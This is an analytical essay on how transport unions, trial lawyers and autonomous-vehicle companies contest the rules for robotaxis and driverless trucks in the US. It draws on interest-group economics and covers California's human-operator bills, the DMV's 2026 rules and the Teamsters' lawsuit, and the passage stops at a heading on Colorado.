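# Trial Lawyers and Transport Unions in the Politics of Self-Driving Vehicles

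## Who are the trial lawyers and transport unions, and what are they fighting over?

Companies in the United States now sell rides and haul freight in vehicles with nobody at the wheel. Federal rules for these vehicles are unfinished, so they are governed by a mix of older vehicle standards, state permits and injury lawsuits. Transport unions and trial lawyers, who represent injured people, are among the most active groups trying to shape the new rules. The unions mostly want laws that keep a trained person in the vehicle, above all in heavy trucks. The trial lawyers oppose rules that reduce what an injured person can recover or restrict where that person can sue. Both groups base their arguments on safety, and both also earn their living from a system in which people do the driving.

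### Robotaxis and driverless trucks

An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving, at least on some roads, without human supervision. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades vehicle automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Farrah (2026), in *Hit the Road, Mac*, testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), distinguished the levels by how much supervision they need. A Level 2 car can steer and brake for itself, but a person must watch the road constantly. A Level 3 car needs a person only in specific situations. A Level 4 vehicle needs nobody but works only within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and a Level 5 vehicle would drive anywhere. The driverless vehicles now in commercial service are Level 4. The level matters in court because a Level 4 crash, unlike a Level 2 crash, usually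 has no human driver to blame.

A robotaxi is a driverless passenger car for hire. The largest operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas on September 1, 2026, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported service in 15 cities at the end of October, with 15 more on the company's list. Newer locations include Las Vegas (KSL, *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*) and San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where Waymo announced service for all riders on October 14 (*From the road*, 2026). California still accounts for a large share of the rides. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, about 51,000 a day, according to company filings with the state cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard,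 2026).

Robotaxis still use some human labour. When a car is stuck or unsure, a company worker advises it remotely. Hubbard counted 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides. Robotaxis remove the driver's job but create a smaller number of jobs in remote support, cleaning and charging, which is one reason unions are interested in robotaxis as well as trucks.

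Driverless heavy trucks run at highway speed on fixed routes between freight terminals, and human drivers usually handle the local trips at either end. A loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds, many times as much as a car, and needs much more room to stop. Aurora Innovation opened the first regular commercial driverless trucking service, between Dallas and Houston, in spring 2025. That October it added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Trucking Dive reported that customers find this route hard to staff and that a driver can hardly finish it in a day. Rallies' investor-news summary *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* later put the network at ten routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

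The fleet is still small. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora's next trucks, which it is introducing with the manufacturer International, carry cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles. Its competitor Kodiak told the trade press in September 2026 that it would start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that the company's safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for this use, was 93% complete. Many automated trucks also still carry a person, and *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) noted that only some of those in Texas run without a backup driver.

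### Who regulates what

The federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, which worked well enough while the two were separate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal standards for brakes, lights, airbags and other equipment. It does not approve new models before sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the agency investigates defects and can order recalls. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration governs trucking companies that cross state lines, with rules on inspections, drivers' qualifications and working hours, including an 11-hour limit on driving in one shift. The length of the Fort Worth to El Paso run makes it awkward for a human driver but attractive to Aurora, whose self-driving trucks don't need rest.

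Some federal standards assume a human driver. The brake standard for cars, for example, calls for a pedal, and in 2026 NHTSA proposed changing it so that automated vehicles could be built without manual brakes. The Department of Transportation was still updating its rules for trucks in October, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

States license drivers, register vehicles, set insurance requirements and write traffic law, and their courts make most injury law. Several have used these powers to decide whether driverless vehicles may operate at all. California requires a permit to deploy them on public roads, and it kept this requirement when it rewrote its rules in 2026, according to Covington's *California’s new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). Until April 28 of that year, the state banned tests of automated vehicles above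 10,000 pounds. Companies can now apply for permits for these heavier vehicles, but they must first test with a driver, then without one, before driverless deployment, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The first truck permits, issued in August, require a safety driver behind the wheel and bar the trucks from most roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, according to The Next Web's *California’s first self-driving trucks are on the road*. Robotaxi companies also need approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission before they carry paying passengers.

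Texas took the opposite course. For years it required little of a driverless vehicle beyond registration, insurance, a recording device and obedience to traffic law. Its legislature did not pass a law requiring state authorisation for commercial operators until 2025. This difference largely explains where the driverless trucks are, and it also explains where each side prefers to fight. A union that loses in Washington can still win in a state capital, while a company that wants to run trucks from coast to coast would rather deal with one regulator than with fifty.

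### The unions

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, with about 1.3 million members, leads the campaign on self-driving trucks. Its members include parcel and freight drivers, as well as workers in warehouses, breweries, airlines and local government. The Transport Workers Union (TWU), with roughly 160,000 members, represents bus and subway workers, most famously in New York City, along with airline and railway staff. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) has around 2 million members, mostly care workers, cleaners and public employees. It joined the dispute because it has backed state laws that let Uber and Lyft drivers unionise, and robotaxis compete directly with those drivers.

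About one in ten American truck drivers belongs to a union. The Teamsters once set pay across much of long-distance trucking through a national contract, but after Congress deregulated the industry in 1980, new, mostly non-union carriers took over the hauling of full truckloads. The union remains strong in parcel delivery and in companies that combine many customers' freight in one trailer. Those companies run trucks every night between their own terminals, on the kind of regular highway route that suits automation best. The Teamsters therefore represent a minority of truckers, but one whose jobs are unusually exposed to automation. Their largest employer is UPS, whose 2023 contract covered about 340,000 people and which is on Farrah's list of AVIA's members.

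In a lawsuit filed in August 2026 against California's new truck rules, Teamsters California estimated that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers in the state. According to Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, a similar number of self-employed drivers could also be affected, for a total of 400,000 or more. This total, given with no date, is best read as an upper limit, because it appears to include nearly everyone who drives a semi-truck in the state, even those who do port runs and local deliveries that today's self-driving highway systems do not attempt. Jenkins (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reported the industry's counterargument that driverless trucks would ease a shortage of drivers.

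The unions' main legislative tool is the human-operator bill, which would require a trained or licensed person inside an automated vehicle, usually a heavy truck. Lawmakers in several states have taken up such bills.

### The trial lawyers

The national body for trial lawyers is the American Association for Justice (AAJ), formerly the Association of Trial Lawyers of America. Separate state associations lobby legislatures and work with AAJ in court. In *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity*, AAJ's chief executive, Lipsen (2026), reported that AAJ filed 34 briefs as an outside party in court cases between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, some of them with the associations of Illinois, Louisiana, Maryland, Massachusetts and Ohio.

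These lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client recovers, commonly about a third. A client who wins $90,000 pays the lawyer $30,000 and usually repays the costs of the case. A client who loses pays no fee, and the lawyer typically absorbs the costs. This lets people sue who could not afford to pay by the hour, but it also means a lawyer has to weigh a case's likely recovery against its costs and the risk of losing before taking it.

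Suppose a claim has a 40% chance of winning $600,000. The lawyer's fee on a win is $200,000, so the expected fee is $80,000. If expert witnesses cost $60,000, the lawyer has a 60% chance of losing that sum, an expected loss of $36,000. That leaves $44,000 to pay for perhaps two years of work. If a legislature caps the award at $300,000, the expected fee falls to $40,000 and only $4,000 remains. Few lawyers would take the case. A liability cap therefore reduces the lawyer's income and can also leave the injured person with no lawyer, so it is hard to separate the profession's interest from its clients' by looking only at its position on caps.

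Road crashes are the main source of this work. They accounted for more than half of the injury trials in state courts in a 2005 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, and most claims settle long before trial. Claims from heavy-truck crashes are especially valuable, because federal law requires most interstate carriers to hold at least $750,000 in liability insurance, while many states let a car owner carry $25,000 or $30,000 for each injured person. Farrah cited a figure of 114,552 large trucks in injury crashes in 2023.

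Automation could cut that flow of cases. In AVIA's comparison, which Farrah presented to the Senate, Waymo had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles on San Francisco's surface streets, against 8.04 for human drivers. AVIA is an industry group and chose the benchmark, but even a much smaller gap would mean fewer clients if robotaxis replaced a large share of driving. The effect on lawyers' income is uncertain, since each remaining case would be against a wealthy company instead of a motorist with minimum insurance. Trial lawyers could earn well from driverless cars if the right to sue their makers survives.

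That proviso explains much of what AAJ does. In June 2026 it opposed an NHTSA proposal that, Lipsen wrote, would reduce the information companies must give the government about crashes involving automated vehicles and Level 2 cars. Such reports help regulators find defects and lawyers find evidence. In July it opposed the change to the brake standard. Lipsen told fellow lawyers that the corporations on the other side sought "to end lawyers’ practices and limit Americans’ rights".

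### The companies and the money

AVIA represents the other side. Farrah listed 33 members, including Waymo, Aurora, Kodiak, Uber, General Motors and Amazon, but not Tesla. In November 2025 AVIA joined a wider coalition called United for Autonomy, which includes the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Trucking Associations and the National Federation of the Blind, whose members stand to gain a way to travel alone. AVIA chiefly wants a single federal framework.

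Official filings show who lobbies but are a poor measure of how hard each side fights over self-driving vehicles. Federal law requires lobbyists to report their total spending every quarter and name the issues they worked on, but not to divide the spending among those issues. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles the reports, puts AAJ's federal lobbying at several million dollars a year and Alphabet's at more than $10 million. AAJ's total also includes work on pesticides, children's online safety and drinking water, and Alphabet's includes lobbying on all of Google's business. AVIA's own budget is small compared with those of its largest members.

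AAJ's political committee gives overwhelmingly to Democrats, and SEIU is one of the party's main supporters. The Teamsters are less predictable. Their president, Sean O'Brien, addressed the Republican convention in 2024, and the union then endorsed no one for president. This gives opponents of driverless trucks a hearing in both parties.

The companies could draw on far more money. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, Hong reported. But Waymo is spending investors' money, and the Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, so each month that a large state stays closed is expensive.

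### The legal terms

Product liability, a central term in the dispute, is the law under which a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product. The defect can be a flaw in the design, a mistake in making one unit, or a missing warning. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in Florida involving a driver who had been relying on Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The jurors put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla. When an automated driving system is in control, there is no human driver to take most of the blame, so claims that used to be about a motorist's carelessness become claims about a company's software.

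Forced arbitration clauses in contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court held that a couple injured in an Uber ride could not take the company before a jury, because their daughter had accepted new terms of service on the mother's phone while ordering food. Robotaxi passengers also agree to terms in an app. Pedestrians usually haven't agreed to any, so after the same crash an injured passenger might have to go to arbitration while an injured pedestrian could sue in court.

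Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Under the existing vehicle safety statute, when a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not impose a different standard on that aspect. If NHTSA allows automated cars without brake pedals, a state that required pedals would probably lose in court. A rule that a licensed person must sit in a truck is harder to preempt, since it concerns how the truck is operated rather than how it is built. Companies that want to remove such rules therefore need help from Congress, where both the unions and the trial lawyers oppose them.

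A savings clause is a sentence in a federal law that preserves state law, often the right to sue under it. The vehicle safety statute has one, which says in effect that meeting a federal standard does not excuse anyone from liability in an ordinary injury suit. The clause does not protect every suit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman sued because her 1987 car had no driver's airbag. The Supreme Court rejected her claim five to four, despite the clause, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. Eleven years later, in *Williamson v. Mazda*, the court allowed a suit over a rear seat with only a lap belt, because leaving manufacturers that choice had not been an important federal aim. A lawyer reading a bill on self-driving vehicles therefore has to check whether it contains a savings clause and whether the rest of the text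 could lead a judge to set the clause aside.

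## How can a safety cause be told apart from self-protection?

Critics of trial lawyers and unions often argue from motive. In the Washington Examiner column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) called the industry that profits from road injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Four days later, de Rugy (2026) extended the charge to unions in *Trial Lawyers and Labor Unions Scheming To Thwart the Driverless Vehicle Revolution*. Economists developed a more careful version of this argument between the 1960s and the 1980s. Other scholars argued nearly the opposite, that people with something to lose are often the ones who notice and report a danger.

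### Who organises and who does not

The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that members of a large group usually won't act together to advance a common interest, even if all of them are rational. Many scholars had assumed that they would. Everyone in the group enjoys a tariff or a favourable law whether or not they helped to win it, and one person's contribution hardly changes the odds, so each member does better by leaving the work to others. Small groups can escape this problem because each member's share of the gain may be large enough to justify paying for the campaign.

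Suppose that driverless freight saved $1 billion a year in California, or about $26 for each of its 39 million residents. If the whole sum came out of the pay of 200,000 drivers, they would lose $5,000 each. An hour of a resident's time is worth about as much as the year's saving, so a resident has little reason to spend it reading the bill, while a driver has good reason to. The average also understates what some drivers could lose. At $60,000 a year each, $1 billion pays about 17,000 drivers, so a minority would probably lose their whole jobs, and nobody would know beforehand which ones.

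With these hypothetical numbers, shoppers gain what drivers lose, so the state as a whole benefits only if the drivers find other useful work or the trucks save something besides wages.

Even a $5,000 stake doesn't give a driver a financial reason to donate. If a $50 contribution raised the chance of victory by one in a million, the driver could expect half a cent a year in return. Two hundred thousand people are a large group in Olson's sense, and he explained lobbying by such groups as a by-product of their other activities. Workers join a union because it bargains with their employer, and often because the contract requires them to pay, and the union spends part of the dues on politics. Olson found a similar pattern in the American Medical Association, which attracted doctors with journals and help in malpractice suits. AAJ also offers its members training and shared case materials for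 their own practices. Texas bans contracts that make workers pay a union, while California allows them for private employers, which helps explain why the Teamsters have more power in Sacramento than in Austin.

The companies are a much better example of a small group. If one company expected to earn $100 million a year from access to a state, and a $500,000 campaign raised the chance of access by one percentage point, the expected return would be $1 million a year, so the company would lobby even if no one else did. Olson also predicted that the largest members of such a group would pay more than their share of the cost, because the smaller ones benefit anyway. AVIA's budget is small compared with those of its biggest members, which fits that prediction.

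The people with no lobby are shoppers and, above all, future victims of truck crashes. These victims cannot organise because they don't know who they are, and this is true whether human drivers or automation would protect them better. Olson's theory therefore explains why drivers are louder than the public, but it doesn't show that the public would disagree with them.

### Rules that someone profits from

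In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), University of Chicago economist George Stigler applied supply and demand to regulation. He argued that industries usually acquire the rules that govern them, and that regulators run those rules mainly for the industries' benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, noted that readers now identify the article with "regulatory capture", a phrase it does not contain.

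Stigler listed four things that an industry or occupation may want from government: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, rules that weaken substitutes, and fixed prices. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, and building unions used building codes against materials that saved labour. A law requiring a driver in every automated truck would similarly raise the cost of the driver's substitute. Stigler argued that legislators go along because an industry that loses a valuable favour will work to replace them, while voters who each lose a little will not notice.

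Stigler's main evidence came from trucking. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. A given load wears the road equally in either case.

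Stigler then compared weight limits across the states. They were higher where farms had more trucks, where more roads had a good surface, and where the average rail haul was longer, which left the railways less exposed to competition from trucks. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation, and an extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for a quarter, and the link with road surface was weak. The railways' interest evidently shaped the rules, but the condition of the roads probably did too.

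Stigler also studied which occupations had won licensing laws. He expected occupations to have less success where their employers could fight back. Licensed occupations worked for businesses less often than unlicensed ones, but Stigler conceded that the state-by-state results were not robust. The comparison suggests that lawyers, who serve a scattered public, should win protection more easily than truck drivers, whose employers have their own lobbyists.

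When Bruce Yandle was a government economist in the 1970s, companies sometimes worried that reviewers would succeed in removing costly rules. To explain this, Yandle used the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support the closures on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they remove legal competitors for a day. Yandle later argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that politicians need both a respectable public reason and the resources of a paying interest. The two groups may still want different details. A Baptist might welcome a ban on Sunday drinking, whereas a bootlegger wants only a ban on legal Sunday sales.

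Yandle's pattern fits both sides of the fight over driverless vehicles. A family that lost someone in a truck crash may want a driver in the cab purely for safety, while the Teamsters also have jobs to protect. On the other side, blind people who want to travel alone have joined a coalition with companies that want to sell them rides. One group can also have both motives, since truck drivers share the road with automated trucks all day and have reason to care about their own safety as well as their pay.

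A rule may improve safety even if some of its backers support it for their own gain. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's theory by allowing that a rule can both improve health or safety and restrict competition. For example, federal testing requirements for new drugs are expensive, and large established companies can afford them far more easily than small ones.

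### Interested groups as watchdogs

John Kenneth Galbraith had a kinder view of organised interests. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that when one side of a market grows powerful, the other side tends to organise against it. Industrial unions organised against giant steel and car companies, and chain stores used their size to bargain with large manufacturers. Galbraith called this countervailing power and wanted government to help weak groups build it, as Congress did for unions in 1935. On this view, unions and trial lawyers are useful partly because few other groups could stand up to a company the size of Alphabet.

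Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, listed countervailing power among the ideas that assumed groups would organise. Olson pointed out that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them. Two organised sides can also settle at the expense of a third that isn't present. A trucking company that already employs drivers might welcome a law requiring human operators, because it would hold back rivals that planned to do without drivers.

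The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, also took a favourable view of interested groups, but for a different reason. They wanted to explain why Congress seemed to spend so little effort watching federal agencies. In what they called police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators give citizens and organised groups ways to examine decisions, complain and sue, and then respond to the complaints. Fire-alarm oversight takes less of legislators' time and can expose problems that a sample would miss.

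The idea applies well to self-driving vehicles because NHTSA does not approve new models before sale. A lawyer with an injured client, or a trucker who sees the same automated truck every night, may learn of a defect before the agency does.

An alarm can still be false. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) discusses later work by McCubbins and Arthur Lupia, whose model gives three reasons to believe an interested source. The source may have spent money or effort, may face a penalty for lying, or may want the same outcome as the legislator. A trial lawyer who brings a lawsuit may spend $60,000 on experts, so the lawsuit is better evidence than a press release. But it is evidence that the lawyer expects to win, and the vehicle could still be safer than an average human driver. Unions and trade associations deal with the same legislators every year, so those legislators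 can penalize them if they are caught lying. Neither wants exactly what the legislator wants. Bawn argued that legislators' preferences on regulation usually lie between those of the winners and the losers, which is a reason to hear both.

These alarms also miss some safety problems. A union has little reason to publicise a crash that a human driver caused and an automated truck would have avoided, and a trial lawyer has little reason to pursue a defect that causes many minor injuries if no single claim would cover the cost of bringing it.

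### What a motive can and cannot show

A selfish motive doesn't make a safety claim false. Heavy trucks damaged roads in the 1930s, whatever the railways hoped to gain from weight limits. Motive affects how far a group's claim can be trusted when nobody can check the facts behind it.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new driverless truck is more dangerous than a human-driven one. The union would oppose the truck 95% of the time if it were more dangerous and 90% of the time if it were not. The union's opposition should then raise the legislator's estimate only to about 31%. The opposition is very weak evidence of danger, but it is no reason to think the truck safer. If the union endorsed the truck, the estimate should fall to about 18%, because an endorsement goes against the union's interest. The same reasoning applies to a manufacturer's assurance that its truck is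 safe and to its rare admission that the truck is unsafe. A reader should judge crash records and test results on their merits, whoever presents them, but should also ask what the presenter left out.

### Five tests

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so the following five tests apply to the rules that companies, unions and lawyers demand. A proposed rule may fail one test for an innocent reason, such as hasty drafting, so the pattern across all five matters more than any single result.

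1. Does the rule track the risk? The Texas load limits did not, because they varied with competition to the railway. Yandle gave another example, the federal law of 1977 that required costly scrubbers on new coal-fired power plants whether or not they burned dirty coal, to the benefit of producers of high-sulphur coal in the East. A human-operator bill that starts at 10,001 pounds covers a large delivery van on a city street along with a loaded tractor-trailer at highway speed. A rule aimed at danger would more likely vary with weight, speed, weather and the system's record.

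2. Is there evidence that it works? Figures on how many people die in truck crashes show that trucks are dangerous, which is a different matter from whether a person in an automated cab prevents crashes. The useful comparison is between automated trucks with and without that person. For liability rules, the evidence would be that the threat of lawsuits leads manufacturers to change their designs. Lawsuits also compensate injured people, and a liability rule may be worth keeping for that reason even if its effect on safety is small.

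3. Does it lapse or loosen when safety is shown? Protective rules tend to outlive their reasons. Stigler noted that the federal board in charge of airlines had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. California's staged permits for automated trucks do loosen as a company's testing advances. A human-operator law with no end date and no safety threshold would leave the driver in place however good the record became. Ordinary injury law adjusts more readily, since fewer crashes produce fewer suits.

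4. Would the group accept a cheaper rule that gives the same safety? Stigler asked why the oil industry had sought import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when it would have valued $2.5 billion in cash equally. The official reason was national defence, but a tariff could have served that purpose and left the profits from restricted imports with the Treasury. Stigler's answer was that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with newcomers. The comparable offer to a union might be strict independent testing of the trucks plus a separate fund for displaced drivers. For trial lawyers it might be a scheme that paid victims quickly without a trial and charged manufacturers for every injury. Refusal would be telling only if the alternative really were as safe, and a group may have honest doubts about that.

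5. Does it produce information that others can use? A person in the cab can record every occasion on which the system needed help, but regulators learn from this only if the company has to report it. Lawsuits can bring internal company documents into the open, although a confidential settlement or forced arbitration often keeps them private. AAJ's opposition to weaker federal crash reporting counts in its favour here. Once the reports are public, researchers and rival companies can check them too, including for evidence that the vehicles are safer than the lawyers suggest.

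## What became of the bills to keep a human in driverless trucks?

Between 2023 and 2026, the California and Colorado legislatures passed four bills that would have required a person on board automated heavy trucks. All four had bipartisan support, and Democratic governors vetoed them all. Kentucky is the only state known to have enacted such a requirement. It was temporary and part of a law that allowed driverless vehicles on the state's roads over the Teamsters' objections.

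| Bill | Vehicles covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) | 10,000 pounds or more | Governor Newsom vetoed it, September 22, 2023 |
| California AB 2286 (2024) | 10,000 pounds or more | Governor Newsom vetoed it, September 27, 2024 |
| California AB 33 (2025) | Vehicles making commercial deliveries | Senate shelved it, September 9, 2025 |
| Colorado HB25-1122 | Commercial vehicles, except light-duty ones | Governor Polis vetoed it, May 29, 2025 |
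| Colorado HB26-1286 | 26,001 pounds or more | Governor Polis vetoed it, May 28, 2026 |
| Texas HB 4402 (2025) | Commercial vehicles | Stalled before a House vote |
| Kentucky HB 7 (2024) | More than 62,000 pounds | Legislature overrode a veto; requirement due to end July 31, 2026 |

### Two vetoes in California

California already banned automated vehicles above 10,000 pounds, so the argument in Sacramento was about who would lift the ban and on what terms. In January 2023, after the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol had begun discussing rules for heavy trucks, Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced AB 316, as FreightWaves reported in *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California*. The bill would have required a "human safety operator physically present" in any automated vehicle over that weight, whether in testing or in service. It would also have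 stopped the two agencies from considering permits until 2029, according to Safety+Health's *California governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. CDLLife's *Bill to outlaw self-driving semis without a human in the cab vetoed* reports that the Senate passed it 36 to 2.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He called it "unnecessary" because existing law already let the DMV write rules for heavy trucks and suspend or revoke a company's permit, StateScoop reported. The DMV and the governor's business development office had both raised concerns about the bill, according to the trucking magazine CCJ.

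Ten days later a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on and dragged her 20 feet. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. The Teamsters cited the episode as proof that the technology was not ready, while the bill's opponents could point out that the DMV had used the very power Newsom's veto message relied on.

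Aguiar-Curry brought the bill back in February 2024 as AB 2286. According to a Teamsters press release, the union official Peter Finn said at the launch that the bill would "protect our streets and good-paying driving jobs". Aguiar-Curry wanted legislators to decide when automated trucking was safe and "when there is a REAL plan for our trucking workers". When the industry complained that the bill was a ban, Aguiar-Curry replied that companies could test and deploy their trucks as long as they kept a person aboard, and accused them of wanting "a ban on humans in trucks".

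The sponsors said openly that protecting jobs was a motive, and the bill would have required the DMV to report on how automated trucks affected both public safety and transport employment. The report would have been due by 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever came later, according to a summary by the state's air-quality regulator, CARB, in *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024). Automated trucks with a perfect safety record could still have received a bad report because they put drivers out of work. Employment is a legitimate concern for a legislature, but it goes beyond road safety.

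Newsom (2024), in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, gave fuller reasons than the year before. Thirty-five jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy automated vehicles, and California was the only state that actively prohibited them. The DMV had just published draft rules with a phased path to driverless operation. The bill's backers had also not accepted several rounds of amendments offered by Newsom's office. California was clearly an outlier, which matters for investment. But the count of 35 is weak evidence about safety, because no company had yet opened a regular driverless freight service on public highways in any of those jurisdictions.

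In 2025 Aguiar-Curry tried a narrower bill. It would have barred automated vehicles without a human operator from delivering goods directly to homes, or to businesses for their own use or for retail sale, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *AB 33* (2025). That covers parcel delivery, the core of the Teamsters' membership at UPS, but not trucks running between freight terminals. A later version, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have barred the DMV from licensing driverless deliveries until the legislature passed another law allowing them. Its findings cited both "potential risks to road safety" and the livelihoods of thousands of drivers. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7, with 15 members not voting, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's office (2025) announced. It cleared a Senate committee in August, but on September 9 Senator Gonzalez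 asked to move it to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025).

### California's rules of April 2026

The DMV finished its own rules while the legislature's bills failed to become law. It published a draft in August 2024, held a workshop and a public hearing, revised the text twice and adopted it on April 28, 2026.

A heavy-truck maker must now test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one before it can apply for a permit to haul freight commercially. It must also prepare a safety case covering the truck's hardware, software and operations, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Only 100,000 miles of each phase have to be driven in California, the Assembly committee noted.

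A large fleet could cover these distances quickly. According to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026), Aurora expected to end the year with 200 driverless trucks. If each drove 500 miles a day, the fleet would cover 500,000 miles in five days. The required mileage is also too low to reveal much about serious crashes. American large trucks travel roughly 330 billion miles a year, and about 114,500 of them were in injury crashes in 2023, or one for every 2.9 million miles. At that rate, a driverless truck as safe as the average human-driven one would have about a 70% chance of finishing both phases, a million miles, without an injury crash. A truck twice as dangerous would have about a 50% chance. The test miles can expose frequent faults, such as hard braking or stopping in a traffic lane, but they can't show that a truck is safer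 than a human driver.

The rules therefore rely mostly on the safety case, which by Covington's count must address 14 subjects. DMV staff will assess its substance and may bring in outside experts, whereas the federal government has only invited companies to publish their own safety assessments and does not approve them. To issue a deployment permit, the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define that phrase, so much will depend on who runs the DMV and how many engineers it can call on.

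Under the rules, driverless vehicles may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads or household furniture. Driverless trucks may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on direct routes between places such as warehouses, terminals and fuel stops. The draft rules that Newsom cited when he vetoed AB 2286 were stricter, confining heavy trucks to roads with limits of 50 mph or more. Companies asked for access to freight yards, which are seldom beside a freeway ramp, and the final rules allow it.

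The reporting rules changed too. Companies no longer have to report every time the automated system handed over control or a test driver took over for safety. They must report system failures, vehicles stuck in traffic lanes, crashes and total miles, plus hard braking during tests. Crash reports will continue even if the federal government stops requiring them, which would matter to lawyers and researchers as much as to the DMV.

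Two provisions bear directly on the unions' demand. The DMV can now restrict a company without revoking its permit, for instance by cutting its fleet, limiting its hours or requiring a test driver or support worker in the vehicle under certain conditions. It can therefore require a human on board for a company with a bad record and lift the requirement when the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The rules also hold anyone who drives a heavy truck remotely to the same 11-hour driving limit as a trucker in the cab. But the DMV confirmed to the Assembly committee that a foreign driving licence is valid for remote work, so companies may base these workers outside the United States. A union whose members lost their driving jobs therefore could not count on organising the remote staff.

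### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California sued on August 5, 2026, in Alameda County Superior Court. Its main claim is that the DMV avoided a detailed public study of economic impact by using a shorter process meant for smaller changes. An agency must prepare that study before it proposes a "major" regulation, one with at least $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year after it takes effect.

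Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the DMV put the cost to people and businesses at $5.8 million. In their complaint, the Teamsters put direct costs at almost $288 million in the first year, about 50 times as much, and at almost $576 million with indirect effects. Their argument relies on the money truck companies would spend on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians as they enter California. To win on this point, the union must persuade a judge that the rules will bring hundreds of millions of dollars of investment into the state within a year, which is also one of the industry's main arguments for the rules.

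The union's long-run estimate of job losses carries less legal weight, because the $50 million test covers one year. The DMV predicted that the rules would eliminate no jobs. That could be nearly true for the first year, when test trucks must carry a safety driver, but it would still leave the public uninformed about later years. The suit also accuses the DMV of failing to weigh the danger to other motorists.

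The Teamsters want the judge to set the new rules aside, stop the DMV from enforcing them and declare them a major regulation. If the union won on every point, the old ban on heavy self-driving trucks would probably return for a time. The win would not permanently require a person in the cab, because the DMV could carry out the study and adopt the same rules again.

In *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called this an obstructionist course for a union that had adapted to earlier technology. Delay is surely part of the aim. But a court can determine the size of the first-year impact without considering why the Teamsters raised the issue, and the gap between $5.8 million and $288 million suggests that one side counted something the other left out.

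The DMV still issued permits to Aurora and Kodiak within days of the filing, and by August 18 its list of permit holders also included Gatik and Plus. The DMV and the state finance department, also a defendant, declined to comment on the suit, which appears to be still pending in December 2026.

### Two vetoes in Colorado

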